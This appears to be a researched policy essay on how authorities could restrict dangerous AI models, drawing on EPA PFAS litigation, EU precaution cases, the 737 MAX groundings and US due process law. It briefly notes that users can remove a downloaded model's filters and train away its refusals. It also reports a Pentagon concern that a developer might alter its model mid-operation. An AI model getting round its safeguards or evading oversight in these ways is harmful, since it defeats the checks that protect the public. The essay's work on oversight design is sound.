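2. The source. EPA investigated and found PFAS in the pesticide's plastic containers, according to DiFrisco (2023). A Texas company, Inhance Technologies, had treated the plastic with fluorine to make it less permeable, and the process had created the PFAS.
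3. The lawsuits. PEER and another group sued Inhance in late 2022. A judge dismissed their case because the government was already suing the company, as PEER (2023) reports, but allowed them to return if EPA did not follow through.
4. The orders. On 1 December 2023, EPA issued two orders forbidding Inhance to produce nine kinds of PFAS. For three of them, including PFOA, it had concluded that only a prohibition could prevent an unreasonable risk (ASDWA's *US Appeals Court Vacates EPA TSCA Orders to Halt Use of PFAS* (2024)).
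5. The court. On 21 March 2024, the Fifth Circuit cancelled both orders.

EPA had used section 5 of TSCA, which covers a "significant new use" of a chemical. But Inhance had been treating containers since 1983, according to the summary of the Fifth Circuit's *Inhance Technologies v. EPA* (2024). Beveridge & Diamond's *What's New?* reports that EPA had recommended the treatment in the 1990s. EPA argued that a use counts as new if the agency did not know about it. The judges rejected this reading, as Farella Braun + Martel's *Appeals Court Holds EPA Exceeded Authority Under Section 5 of TSCA* describes.

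The containers were no safer after the decision, but EPA had to use section 6 to restrict an existing use, and that section requires it to consider the costs of a restriction. Holland & Knight (2024) describes the orders as an unlawful attempt to avoid that analysis. Section 5 was quicker, and EPA may have thought the danger justified reading it broadly. But section 5 covers new uses, and further testing could not have changed the fact that the process was 40 years old.

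In April 2024, PEER and its partner asked EPA for a rule under section 6. On 10 July EPA agreed to start work, and two weeks later the groups sued to get a rule on PFOA. The judge dismissed the case because EPA had already done all the law required at that stage, and the groups appealed (National Law Review). In 2025 Inhance sued EPA to stop it releasing the company's test data (Farella Braun + Martel). In mid-2026 Beveridge & Diamond listed 14 chemicals for which EPA had to propose section 6 rules, and none was a PFAS. Nearly six years after PEER's test, a rule on the containers did not appear close.

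An AI evaluator cannot choose which legal power an authority uses, but it can collect the facts that each power requires. These include the date the model went on sale for an EU case, and the developer's exact promise for a US deception case. An official should decide which power to use before commissioning an expensive second trial.

### Precaution in EU law

The precautionary principle allows EU institutions to protect people from a serious risk before scientists are certain whether it exists or how large it is. *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) is the leading case on how much evidence the institutions need before they act.

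Farmers fed animals the antibiotic virginiamycin to speed their growth. Denmark feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, which could make a related human medicine less useful. Denmark banned the product in January 1998. The EU followed in December, although its scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not justify Denmark's ban. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, sued.

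The EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) held that a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning scientifically unverified conjecture. But it upheld the ban because the EU institutions had experiments suggesting that resistance could spread, including one in live rats, and several expert bodies had recommended phasing out such uses. The institutions did not have to wait for patients to fall ill, and they could disagree with their scientific committee if they gave reasons of at least comparable scientific quality.

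The AI Act sets a similar condition, under which the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can order a developer to reduce a model's risk. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a small chance of an enormous harm can be serious. "Substantiated" suggests that the Commission needs data about the model, not just a plausible story. But a "concern" is less than a finding that harm is more likely than not. No court has interpreted the phrase yet.

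The hypothetical trial would probably be more than conjecture, because it compared people who had the model with people who did not.

When a decision depends on complex science, EU judges mostly look for a manifest error, but they can still be demanding about the evidence. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said judges must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and that it supports the conclusions. The Commission would need stronger proof to impose a fine than to order a company to reduce a risk. In competition cases, the company gets the benefit of any doubt about whether it broke the rules, and AI developers will surely ask for the same treatment.

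### When the honest answer is "2% to 5%"

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, has a more mathematical test. When an IVO weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, it must consider the probability and size of both. If a catastrophe would cost $50 billion and the model's expected benefits are $2 billion, the expected loss is $50 billion multiplied by the probability of the catastrophe, which exceeds the expected benefits when that probability is above 4%.

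| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss | Expected benefits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1 billion | $2 billion | Passes |
| 3.5% | $1.75 billion | $2 billion | Passes |
| 4% | $2 billion | $2 billion | Fails narrowly, because benefits must outweigh risk |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | Fails |

Suppose the IVO's estimate is a range from 2% to 5%, with every value in it equally likely. The average is 3.5%, which passes, and there is a two-in-three chance that the true figure is below 4%. An official who had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the model failed would lose.

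The bill asks whether the developer's safeguards are adequate to "ensure" that benefits outweigh the risk. An IVO could reasonably say that a one-in-three chance of failure does not meet that standard. It also has an incentive to say so, because it can lose its licence for approving a model that later fails. The same estimate can justify approving or rejecting the model, depending on who has to prove what. Congress should specify whether a model passes on the average estimate or only if the IVO is, say, 90% confident that the safeguards are adequate.

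The IVO should report the range, because a single figure of 3.5% would hide this problem. It should also explain how it chose the range, and state that the result changes at 4% and how much of the estimate is judgment. The hypothetical trial alone could not produce such a narrow range, because its interval for the model's effect ran from 1.5 to 38.5 percentage points, and the IVO would also have to guess how many people would attempt an attack.

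More testing may be worth a delay. Suppose the benefits and the risk both accrue evenly over one year. Releasing the model immediately is worth $250 million on average, after subtracting the expected loss. If a perfect test could reveal the true probability, the developer would release the model only if that probability was below 4%, and the average value would rise to about $333 million. The test would justify delaying the release by up to three months. Real tests are less informative, so they justify shorter delays.

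Reducing the risk would often be better than measuring it more precisely. A filter that halved the probability would lower the range to 1–2.5% and the expected loss to at most $1.25 billion. The model would then pass at every probability in that range, even if the filter also eliminated $500 million of its benefits.

The developer will probably dispute the benefits as well. If it persuades the IVO that they are worth $3 billion, the limit rises from 4% to 6% and the original model passes without a filter. The developer knows its business best, but it also has a strong incentive to overestimate the benefits. The bill does not specify how to value a human life or whether to subtract benefits that customers could get from a rival model. The Under Secretary could settle both points in the minimum requirements for assessments.

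The benefit test applies to the IVO's assessment and its duty to refer a model to the Secretary, but not to the Secretary's own decision on an emergency order. A model with a 2% chance of catastrophe could therefore pass the IVO's test because of its benefits, and the Secretary could still find that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This makes some sense, because the people harmed in a catastrophe may get few of the benefits. But if the Secretary ignored large benefits, the developer could argue that the order was arbitrary.

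The Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at the hearing, which may be a fairly low standard. In federal procurement rules, the same phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief. Under those rules, agencies can suspend a contractor temporarily on adequate evidence, but they need a preponderance of the evidence to exclude one for longer. A court might adopt the procurement definition, although Congress would do better to define the phrase.

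### Early warnings or firmer evidence

The best argument for waiting is that mistaken precautions can do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine was linked to cases of paralysis. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because regulation creates risks too. EPA, for example, neglected the dangers of asbestos substitutes. A weak case can also damage the authority that brings it, as EPA's long retreat after 1991 suggests. AI developers can add that a suspension might block medical or security work and that a larger trial may take only months.

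Supporters of early action reply that the firmest evidence of harm often comes from counting people who have already been harmed. If the EPA had waited until it could isolate the effects of leaded petrol, more children would have breathed in lead. Waiting also rewards developers for withholding access, because evaluators then take longer to prove anything. Some decisions about AI are also irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall every copy.

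False alarms may be less common than critics suggest. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment and judged that only four were false alarms. The science was still unsettled in some of the other cases, so the true number could be higher. The count also doesn't measure what the precautions cost.

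Both sides have a point, but they are often arguing about different measures. In the example above, suspending the model for good would lose $2 billion of benefits, so it makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 4%. A filter that cost $100 million and halved the risk would be worth ordering at any probability above 0.4%. An official who thought the probability was 1% should therefore order the filter and leave the model on sale. By the same reasoning, a short suspension needs less proof than a permanent one, as long as it ends on time.

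## Acting before the evidence is complete: lessons from aviation

Aviation regulators often restrict aircraft before anyone knows exactly what went wrong. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) imposes these restrictions. It also certifies aircraft designs and licenses airlines and pilots. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents but cannot ground an aircraft.

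### The FAA's fast powers

The FAA's usual tool is the airworthiness directive, a binding rule that requires operators to inspect, repair or stop flying a type of aircraft. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues a directive when it finds that an unsafe condition exists in a product and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. It does not have to show that the manufacturer broke a rule. Each flight that does not comply with a directive is a separate violation, but an operator can propose a different fix that provides an acceptable level of safety.

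The FAA normally publishes a draft directive and invites comments. In an emergency, it sends the directive straight to owners and operators and takes comments later. They must comply as soon as they receive it. A separate statute lets the FAA issue an immediate order when it determines that an air safety emergency exists. Anyone with a substantial interest in that order has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

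The FAA can also suspend or revoke a certificate, such as a pilot's licence or an airline's permission to operate, if safety and the public interest require it. An appeal to the NTSB normally puts the FAA's order on hold. In an emergency the order takes effect at once, and the following deadlines apply, according to the U.S. Code's *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020) and the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*:

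- The holder has 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the NTSB to review whether there really is an emergency.
- The NTSB must rule on that request within 5 days. If it finds no emergency, the order goes on hold.
- The holder has 10 days to appeal against the order itself.
- An NTSB judge must complete the hearing within 30 days, unless the holder agrees to a slower timetable.
- The NTSB must decide the appeal within 60 days.

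The NTSB does not have to accept the FAA's view of the facts. Congress added the five-day review in 2000, with support from pilots' unions and airline associations, as AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* recounts. Before then, the FAA could keep an order in force during the appeal just by declaring that an emergency existed.

The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could last 45 days without any outsider examining the evidence. An AI law could borrow the NTSB's review by having a small specialist board check the claim of an emergency within the first week. But the NTSB reviews only orders against certificates, so an airline that objects to the grounding of a whole fleet has to go to court.

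### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in that situation. As first certified, MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could set it off.

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA first reserved the right to review MCAS, then handed final approval back to Boeing. The FAA's own certification engineers studied the system in detail only after the first crash, as Insurance Journal (2020) reported.

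In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in at least six internal documents, but the company could find no record of telling the FAA, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

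| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March 2017 | The FAA certifies the first 737 MAX model |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, after a faulty sensor triggers MCAS more than 20 times |
| 7 November 2018 | The FAA issues an emergency directive on how pilots should respond, without mentioning MCAS |
| 11 December 2018 | An FAA review board sees a forecast of more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixes MCAS |
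| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing all 157 people on board |
| 11 March 2019 | China grounds the MAX; the FAA lets it keep flying |
| 12 March 2019 | The EU grounds it; the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, sees "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" |
| 13 March 2019 | Canada grounds it, and the FAA follows at 3 p.m. |

FAA officials had removed MCAS from the draft of the November directive because they thought an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Most MAX pilots learned of the system three days later, when Boeing described it to airlines.

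The December forecast projected 15 crashes over 30 years, but it implied only about a 2% chance of another crash before July 2019, by which time Boeing expected to fix MCAS. The forecast covered about 4,800 aircraft, so 15 crashes is roughly one for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. The few hundred MAXs then flying would complete only about 200 such years before July.

The 2% figure depended heavily on the assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. If only 90 did, the chance of a crash would be about 20%. The simulator test was a good reason to doubt the assumption, but the FAA apparently did not know about the test.

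### Three days in March

After the second Boeing 737 Max crash, the FAA said it lacked data linking the two accidents. More than 40 countries acted before it did, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets*. Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, admitted that the satellite data he relied on was not conclusive but said a "threshold has been crossed", GeekWire reported.

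On the morning of 13 March, Boeing called the FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami. The company showed him the two flight paths overlaid, and they looked alike. Investigators had also found a part from the Ethiopian aircraft's wing showing that the flaps were up, and MCAS works only with the flaps up. Before anyone had read the flight recorders, Bahrami told Elwell that they had to ground the fleet.

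In the FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), Elwell found only "some similarities" between the accidents that warranted investigating a possible shared cause. The statute required him to find an emergency, but not to establish why either aircraft had crashed, so the FAA's insistence on better data was largely its own choice.

That choice had some merit, since two crashes can have different causes and a mistaken grounding strands passengers. But the FAA already had reason to distrust its earlier judgment, because its December forecast implied only about a 1% chance of another MCAS crash by 10 March. Either something very unlikely had happened, or the crash had another cause, or the forecast was badly wrong. I think that was enough to justify grounding the planes for a few days while investigators examined the wreckage.

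### Getting the MAX back into the air

The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA proposed a permanent directive in August 2020 and received about 230 submissions. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new software that compares two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they disagree significantly. The software also limits MCAS to one activation per event and keeps it weak enough for pilots to overcome with the control column. Operators also had to move some wiring, test the sensors and test-fly each aircraft, and pilots needed simulator training.

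Experts who had played no part in the original certification reviewed the changes. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that the agency also took back the job of inspecting and approving each newly built MAX. On 18 November 2020 it lifted the grounding and issued the directive, which required repairs to each aircraft before it could fly (FAA, 2020). Europe's regulator, EASA (2020), proposed its own directive instead of adopting the American one.

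The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But the process left the FAA with a poor understanding of MCAS and did not ensure that Boeing's delegated staff were independent enough. Two of the office's 14 recommendations remain open.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do certification work on the agency's behalf. The FAA also cannot delegate certain findings about a critical new design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. An expert panel created by the Act made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on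 Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

The rule on assumptions is the one most worth copying for AI. A developer may argue that a dangerous model is safe because its filters stop 99% of harmful requests. An authority can leave much of the routine checking to the developer or a licensed evaluator, but it should test that figure itself. It should also demand all the developer's relevant test results, including any the developer considers unrepresentative.

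### A one-day grounding

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that covers an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Eight of the 177 people on board suffered minor injuries, according to CBS News. The FAA began collecting data on related aircraft the same day. On 6 January it found an unsafe condition, as it later told operators, and issued its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2024).

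The directive grounded about 171 aircraft, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Orders Grounding of Some MAX 9 Airplanes*. The published version, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024), took effect on 18 January.

This decision was much easier than the one in 2019 because the failed part was obvious and the FAA could require inspections without knowing why it had failed. AviationPros' *FAA Grounds Boeing 737 MAX 9s* reported that each inspection would take four to eight hours, but the FAA did not approve the final inspection instructions until 24 January. An authority that issues an order quickly also needs people ready to work out the conditions for lifting it.

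The older 737-900ER has a similar door plug, but the FAA only recommended inspections rather than ordering them, since none of that aircraft's plugs had blown out. After restricting one AI model, an authority could likewise warn users of a closely related model while it waits for tests on that model.

### Investigators who cannot give orders

The NTSB later blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. No inspector checked the work on the door plug because nobody had properly documented it, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. The NTSB also found that weak FAA oversight had contributed to the accident, a conclusion the FAA might have been slower to reach about itself.

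The NTSB has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. It can demand records, examine wreckage and recommend changes, but the FAA decides whether to require them. The FAA has to consider costs and defend its rules in court, so it may reasonably reject some good safety ideas that the NTSB is still free to recommend.

The Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, must by law answer each NTSB recommendation to the department within 90 days. The answer is public and must state whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with a timetable for any action and reasons for any refusal.

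The NTSB has made more than 15,000 recommendations since 1967 to federal agencies, states and companies, and by its own count recipients have adopted over 80% of them. Adoption can take more than a decade. In 1996, a fuel tank explosion on TWA flight 800 killed 230 people. The NTSB recommended that year that the FAA reduce flammable vapour in fuel tanks, and the FAA finished the main rule in 2008.

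A 90-day deadline for responding would be far too slow for an imminent danger, but it would suit an evaluator's ordinary recommendations. The FRONTIER Act does not require the Secretary of Commerce to answer referrals, and the EU's AI Office can close a qualified alert without giving reasons. A duty to publish reasons would at least let outsiders see which warnings officials rejected.

Federal law also bars the NTSB's conclusions from lawsuits for damages. Manufacturers and airlines lend the NTSB technical staff during an investigation, and they would be more guarded if its conclusions could cost them billions. The rule also keeps investigators out of arguments over who should pay. Victims can still use the factual record and hire their own experts to interpret it.

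The NTSB rule limits what people can use in lawsuits against anyone, including the manufacturer, whereas the FRONTIER Act's protection for evaluators limits lawsuits against the evaluator. A rule like the NTSB's might persuade AI developers to give evaluators more access, but it would be unfair to victims who could not see the underlying logs. Lawmakers should adopt it only if those logs are available to both sides. If the rule covered only lawsuits for damages, as the NTSB's does, states could still use an evaluator's conclusions when suing for penalties or a court order.

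### Grounding a model

The airworthiness directive suits AI well in one respect. Aircraft of one design can share a defect, and copies of one AI model share any weakness in the model because their weights are identical. How dangerous a weakness is also depends on the tools and filters around the model, so an order should name those as well as the model version.

FAA directives still apply after an owner modifies an aircraft. If the change affects the required repair, the owner must ask the FAA to approve another way of complying. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also normally cover modified versions of a model.

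Stopping a model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier than grounding a fleet, because the developer can cut off access within minutes. The 2019 order let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. An AI order should also specify how to handle work in progress, since an agent that stops halfway through updating a hospital's records could do harm. The FAA also allowed test flights without passengers. An AI authority should let evaluators and the developer keep testing a suspended model, because otherwise nobody can show that a fix works.

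The comparison is weaker on evidence. The FAA has decades of data on failed parts, crashes and near misses, and a crash leaves little doubt that something went wrong. AI authorities have few serious incidents to count, and a model's contribution to an attack may never be discovered. The FAA's fast decisions in these cases also followed accidents. In December 2018, when it had only a forecast, it let the aircraft keep flying. An AI authority will often have only a forecast, so it should decide in advance what test result would justify a temporary restriction.

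Aviation has no equivalent of a model whose weights anyone can download. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. An authority can order a developer to stop distributing a model, and perhaps order hosting sites and cloud companies to drop it. Such orders make the model harder for casual users to find, but do little to stop an attacker who already has a copy.

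The EU's power to recall a model is therefore much weaker once the weights are public. Software updates do not fix this, because users can keep the old version. Users can also remove filters and train away a model's refusals. An evaluator should therefore test a model intended for public download without its safeguards, and after the kind of further training an attacker might try.

In the hypothetical case, if the developer planned to publish the weights, it could no longer point to its filters in response to the trial. An authority with the power to delay publication could ask the developer to offer the model through its own servers for three months first, while evaluators ran a larger trial. If the larger trial found no effect, the developer would have lost three months of open distribution. If it confirmed the danger, the authority could still block the release of the weights.

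## The developer's right to be heard and to go to court

An authority that acts on a forecast will sometimes be wrong, and the developer is often the first to notice, because it knows its own model best. A hearing gives the developer a chance to correct the mistake. But a developer with a weak case can also use it to stall, so each step in the procedure has to be worth the delay.

### What a developer can fairly demand

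The times below are rough estimates for the hypothetical trial, in which 14 of 40 novices succeeded with the model and 6 of 40 without it.

| Demand | Time it adds | Error it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the model version, the alleged danger and the legal power | A day or two | Acting against the wrong version, or misunderstanding how the product works |
| The evidence, including logs and graders' records | Up to a week | Counting a success that a grader scored wrongly |
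| Time to reply | Two weeks | Missing facts that only the developer has, such as how often its filters work |
| A chance to rerun the test | Days to reanalyse the logs, months to repeat the trial | Mistaking chance, or one laboratory's error, for a danger |
| An impartial decision-maker | Almost none | Letting an official defend an earlier opinion |
| Written reasons | A few days | Skipping a step, such as the one from the harmless stand-in to the real task |
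| Review by a court | Months, though the order can stay in force | Using a power that the authority does not have |

Everything except the court case and a full repeat of the trial would take about a month. The demand for a repeat is the hardest to judge, because the developer may mainly want the delay. A fair compromise is to give the developer the protocol and the tasks so that it can run its own trial while any restriction stays in force.

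An impartial decision-maker can come from within the agency. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court let a state medical board investigate a doctor and then judge the case. Even so, an official who pressed for the order is a poor choice to weigh the developer's reply, so a hearing officer under the FRONTIER Act should be someone who did not work on the order.

Even a few days' notice can matter to a developer, as the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows. When the department designated the company a supply-chain risk in early 2026, it relied on a single memo, which described a risk that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic did not see the memo until after it sued.

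Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access or change a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before deploying it. Lin held that the Pentagon should have given Anthropic a chance to explain this before the designation, since the Pentagon had shown no urgency.

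Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate designation under a different statute on 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting. Challenges to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would also go to the Washington courts, so developers cannot assume that Lin's approach would apply.

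### The three factors of Mathews v. Eldridge

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's property or liberty without "due process of law", and companies have this protection too. The leading case on how much process is due is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge lost his disability benefits before he had a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because such decisions depend mostly on medical reports that a claimant can answer in writing, and because he would get back pay if he won later. Courts still use the three factors it set out. In the hypothetical case, they would apply as follows:

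1. The private interest. A very large developer at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's revenue range earns about $4.6 million a day, so a 45-day suspension of its only model would cost about $205 million. Unlike Eldridge, it could not normally get the money back, because the federal government is immune from most such claims.
2. The risk of error, and how much extra procedure would reduce it. The trial leaves the size of the model's effect very uncertain. Letting the developer see the logs and reply would catch many mistakes cheaply. A new trial with 146 novices would reveal more but take months.
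3. The government's interest. This includes preventing an attack while the hearing goes on, as well as the cost of the hearing itself.

Whether the hearing should come before the order depends on the measure. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the model has a 3.5% chance of causing a $50 billion catastrophe over a year and would bring $2 billion in benefits. If a hearing takes ten days, suspending the model during that time would avoid an expected loss of about $48 million but give up about $55 million in benefits, so the hearing should come first. A filter that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk would avoid an expected loss of about $24 million over the same ten days and cost less than $3 million, so the authority should order it at once and hold the hearing afterwards.

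Courts accept less procedure before a measure takes effect when the measure does less harm, although judges applying *Mathews* do not calculate like this and the figures are invented. If officials learned that someone was using the model to prepare an attack, they could also justify an immediate suspension.

### When the hearing can follow the order

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors shut down a dangerous mine immediately. The operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. Mine owners pointed to orders inspectors had issued by mistake. In response, the Court considered whether the procedure had enough safeguards, and it counted the law's clear definition of danger as one of them. An inspector had to find that the mine could reasonably be expected to cause serious injury before anyone could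 fix the problem.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk gives officials much less guidance than the mining definition does. Congress could borrow the mining definition, which would strengthen the government's case for acting before a hearing.

*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) concerned a bank president whom regulators suspended after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to them. He faced a wait of up to 90 days for a hearing and a decision. The Court accepted the wait, partly because the indictment gave some independent assurance that the suspension was not baseless. A report from an independent verification organisation (IVO) could give similar assurance about an order against an AI developer, but it would be weaker than an indictment's if the IVO had reason to be overcautious.

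The hearing still has to come soon enough to be useful. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on a horse. The Court allowed the suspension but faulted the state for not guaranteeing a prompt hearing, because the trainer could have served the whole suspension before getting one. Courts would probably uphold the FRONTIER Act's deadlines, which are shorter than those in *Mallen*, but they might not uphold a two-week suspension of a model if the hearing came in the fourth week.

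### Evidence in national security cases

Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in 2012, near a naval installation. CFIUS, the government committee on foreign investment, found that the purchase threatened national security, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Neither CFIUS nor the president had shown Ralls the evidence. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that this violated due process. According to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014), Ralls was entitled to the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. The law firm Paul Hastings notes that the government could withhold classified material.

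After the ruling, the government handed over a large amount of unclassified evidence and claimed privilege over parts of only two documents, according to Mondaq's *US government produces unclassified documents in litigation regarding CFIUS review*. That suggests secrecy had not been the main obstacle to disclosure. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied a similar rule to Hesai, a maker of laser sensors that the Defense Department had listed as a "Chinese military company". Unless the department could show a specific need for urgency, it had to disclose its unclassified evidence before the listing and let the company reply in writing.

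The evidence useful to an AI developer would be the evaluator's protocol, logs and grading records. An evaluator outside government would hold most of these in unclassified form. Officials should also hand over results that favour the developer, such as a second team's finding of no effect.

### Can a private evaluator's finding bind a developer?

A developer that has had a fair hearing can still argue that the whole scheme is unconstitutional. One argument concerns the evaluator's role:

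1. Only the government may make decisions that bind a company. The courts broadly agree, and *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) is the classic example.
2. The evaluator is a private body. This is true of an IVO, though not of a government tester such as CAISI.
3. The evaluator's finding decides what happens to the model. The argument usually fails here, because an official makes the decision.

The best recent test of the third premise involves FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. It tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities through a fast procedure, alleging more than 35,000 violations of an earlier order. The expulsion would have taken effect before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviewed it. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision, and FINRA changed its rules.

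In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's case, finding that FINRA is private but subordinate to the SEC, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. She did not decide whether Alpine had a right to a jury. The firms would have to take that claim directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

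Government approval can be largely passive. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates the figures used to set each carrier's contribution. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) treats those figures as approved if it does not object within 14 days. Judges may require more active approval for an order that takes a product off the market.

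The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers look safe from this objection, because the Secretary makes the finding and issues the order. A law that banned the release of any model without an IVO's approval would be much more vulnerable. Such a law could reduce that risk by letting the developer appeal to a government official before the refusal took effect, as FINRA's new rules do for expulsions.

### Does a fine need a jury?

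The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law". A developer facing a fine would argue:

1. A civil penalty is meant to punish, so a claim for one is the kind of case that needs a jury. The Supreme Court agreed in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024).
2. The authority imposed the penalty without a jury. This was true of the SEC, which had fined a hedge fund manager in its own proceedings. It is not true if the authority has to sue to collect.
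3. No exception applies. Congress can leave some "public rights", such as immigration and patents, to agencies. *Jarkesy* makes it risky to rely on this exception when a claim resembles an old one such as fraud.

A 2026 Supreme Court ruling gives lawmakers a way around the second premise. The FCC had ordered AT&T to pay $57 million for mishandling customers' location data. On 4 June the Court upheld the FCC's penalty procedure by eight votes to one, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. Under that procedure, a company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department must then prove the case from the beginning before a jury. Until it does, the company owes no interest and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid penalty against it. The drawback is that the Justice Department may decide not to sue, which would leave the authority with a penalty it cannot collect.

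Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, the Attorney General would sue to collect the penalty for disobeying an emergency order, so the developer could have a jury. But the bill would bar anyone from re-examining a final order's validity in that lawsuit. The jury would decide only whether the developer disobeyed, not whether the model was ever dangerous. The developer would contrast this with the AT&T case, where the FCC's findings carried no weight at trial. The government would answer that the penalty punishes disobedience, just as courts punish people who ignore an injunction. That answer is probably good enough, provided the developer had a real chance to challenge the order earlier.

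The Seventh Amendment does not apply in state courts. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury under the state's Unfair Competition Law, so a judge can decide that part of the state's case against OpenAI.

### Does blocking a model restrict speech?

1. The First Amendment protects software and what it writes. This is partly right. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that it protects source code, which programmers use to exchange ideas. Model weights are a weaker case because people cannot read them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.
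2. An order against a model is aimed at speech. That depends on the order. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech, but the ban was aimed at what the program did. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing the sale of TikTok on a similar basis, because the government's concern was Chinese access to users' data.
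3. Courts presume that stopping speech in advance is unconstitutional. They do, but the presumption has limits. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

An order to filter out answers on one subject restricts much less than a suspension, but it looks more like censorship of that subject. Officials can reduce this problem by specifying what the model must not enable, such as an untrained person completing the hazardous task, and letting the developer decide how to prevent it.

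If judges treated an order as censorship, its timing would become a serious weakness. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to approve a film quickly or go to court and justify a ban. A 45-day provisional order under the FRONTIER Act might fail that requirement.

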